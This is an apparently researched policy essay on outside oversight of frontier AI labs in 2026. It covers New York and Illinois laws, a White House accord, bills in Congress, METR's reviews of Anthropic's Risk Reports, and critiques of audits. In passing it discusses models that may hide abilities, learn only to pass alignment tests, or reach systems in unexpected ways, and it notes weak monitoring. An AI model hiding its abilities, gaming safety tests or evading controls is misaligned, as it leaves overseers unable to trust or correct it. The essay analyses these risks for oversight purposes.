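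New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The 72-hour limit leaves executives less time to agree on a favourable account, but a report written that quickly may be wrong.

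Illinois went further on audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Outside auditors could then ask each year what happened to internal safety staff's recommendations, though they may choose not to.

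### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that could bring in auditors sooner. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

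| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

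The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That describes the Hugging Face breach well. But the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31 and receive the first findings much later. The board review is only an aim. None of the published commitments gives the new safety teams the power to block a launch or protects them from dismissal.

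Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House has considered making the accord binding. The companies may still take it seriously for that reason, since ignoring a voluntary deadline would strengthen the case for making it compulsory.

Three major AI proposals are before Congress, but none is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and these evaluators would not depend on the companies for their jobs or access.

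The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Mowshowitz writes that a draft Anthropic shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. If Congress passed a law like that draft, safety staff could lose some of the protection that states have given them.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

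The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports for about a year, so its work offers an early test of outside review. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument has several steps:

- The models probably don't have strong abilities that they are hiding.
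- The harm to expect from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If it did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training. That argument weakens with each more capable model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

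The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But a reviewer who only reads a report can't question the staff who wrote it or check what they left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its feedback.

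In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information.

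METR published its first work under these terms on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

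| METR's review | What METR used | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| METR (2026), published in May, on automated research | The February Risk Report and other non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October, on misalignment | The internal August Risk Report only | Risk low, mainly because of limited abilities |
| METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), November | The private August report and extensive other data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

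The private report explains part of METR's doubt about the threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From figures in the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. If that figure were 5% too low, the true one would be about 2.07. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2.

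METR's reviews have had a more visible effect on Anthropic's reports than on its releases. The May review found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and METR expected a corrected report. By then, the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, was already in use. The November review covered models from July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. An outside review that arrives after the decision to launch can't stop the launch, but it can help staff who raised the same doubts be taken more seriously next time.

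### Objections to audits and disclosure

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that anyone is ready to audit whether a model is safe, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company ran its tests without learning whether the model is safe. Cotra would rather companies published the evidence so that more people could debate it.

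An audit of procedure can still catch lapses like OpenAI's missing monitors without having to settle any question about alignment. Anthropic says publishing some of its evidence could help malicious users or competitors. That is a serious concern for details of how to train a more capable model, but a less convincing reason to publish a summary that is more confident than the private one.

Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, doubts METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. A bank can't send its supervisors away for reaching conclusions it dislikes. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR itself discloses these ties and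 the fact that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs.

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything and could lose that permission by publishing harsh reviews, but so far it has published uncomfortable findings.

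Commercial auditors are paid by the companies they judge. The European law tries to limit this conflict of interest. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result. The FTC had to approve Facebook's assessor. Illinois will at least require large labs to be audited, so a lab that drops a critical auditor will have to hire another and explain the change to it. The lab might still look for an auditor who asks easier questions.

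The third worry is that disclosure rules, like the 2026 verdicts against Meta, will discourage companies from doing safety research. Safety staff would then have weaker evidence when they ask for a delay.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring the research. A platform that skips its annual risk assessment breaks the European law whether or not anyone proves harm, so it can no longer avoid legal risk by not looking for problems. SB 53 makes it safer for companies to report problems by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. But companies still decide how thoroughly to investigate, and regulators need enough expertise to tell a thorough study from one that was unlikely to find anything.
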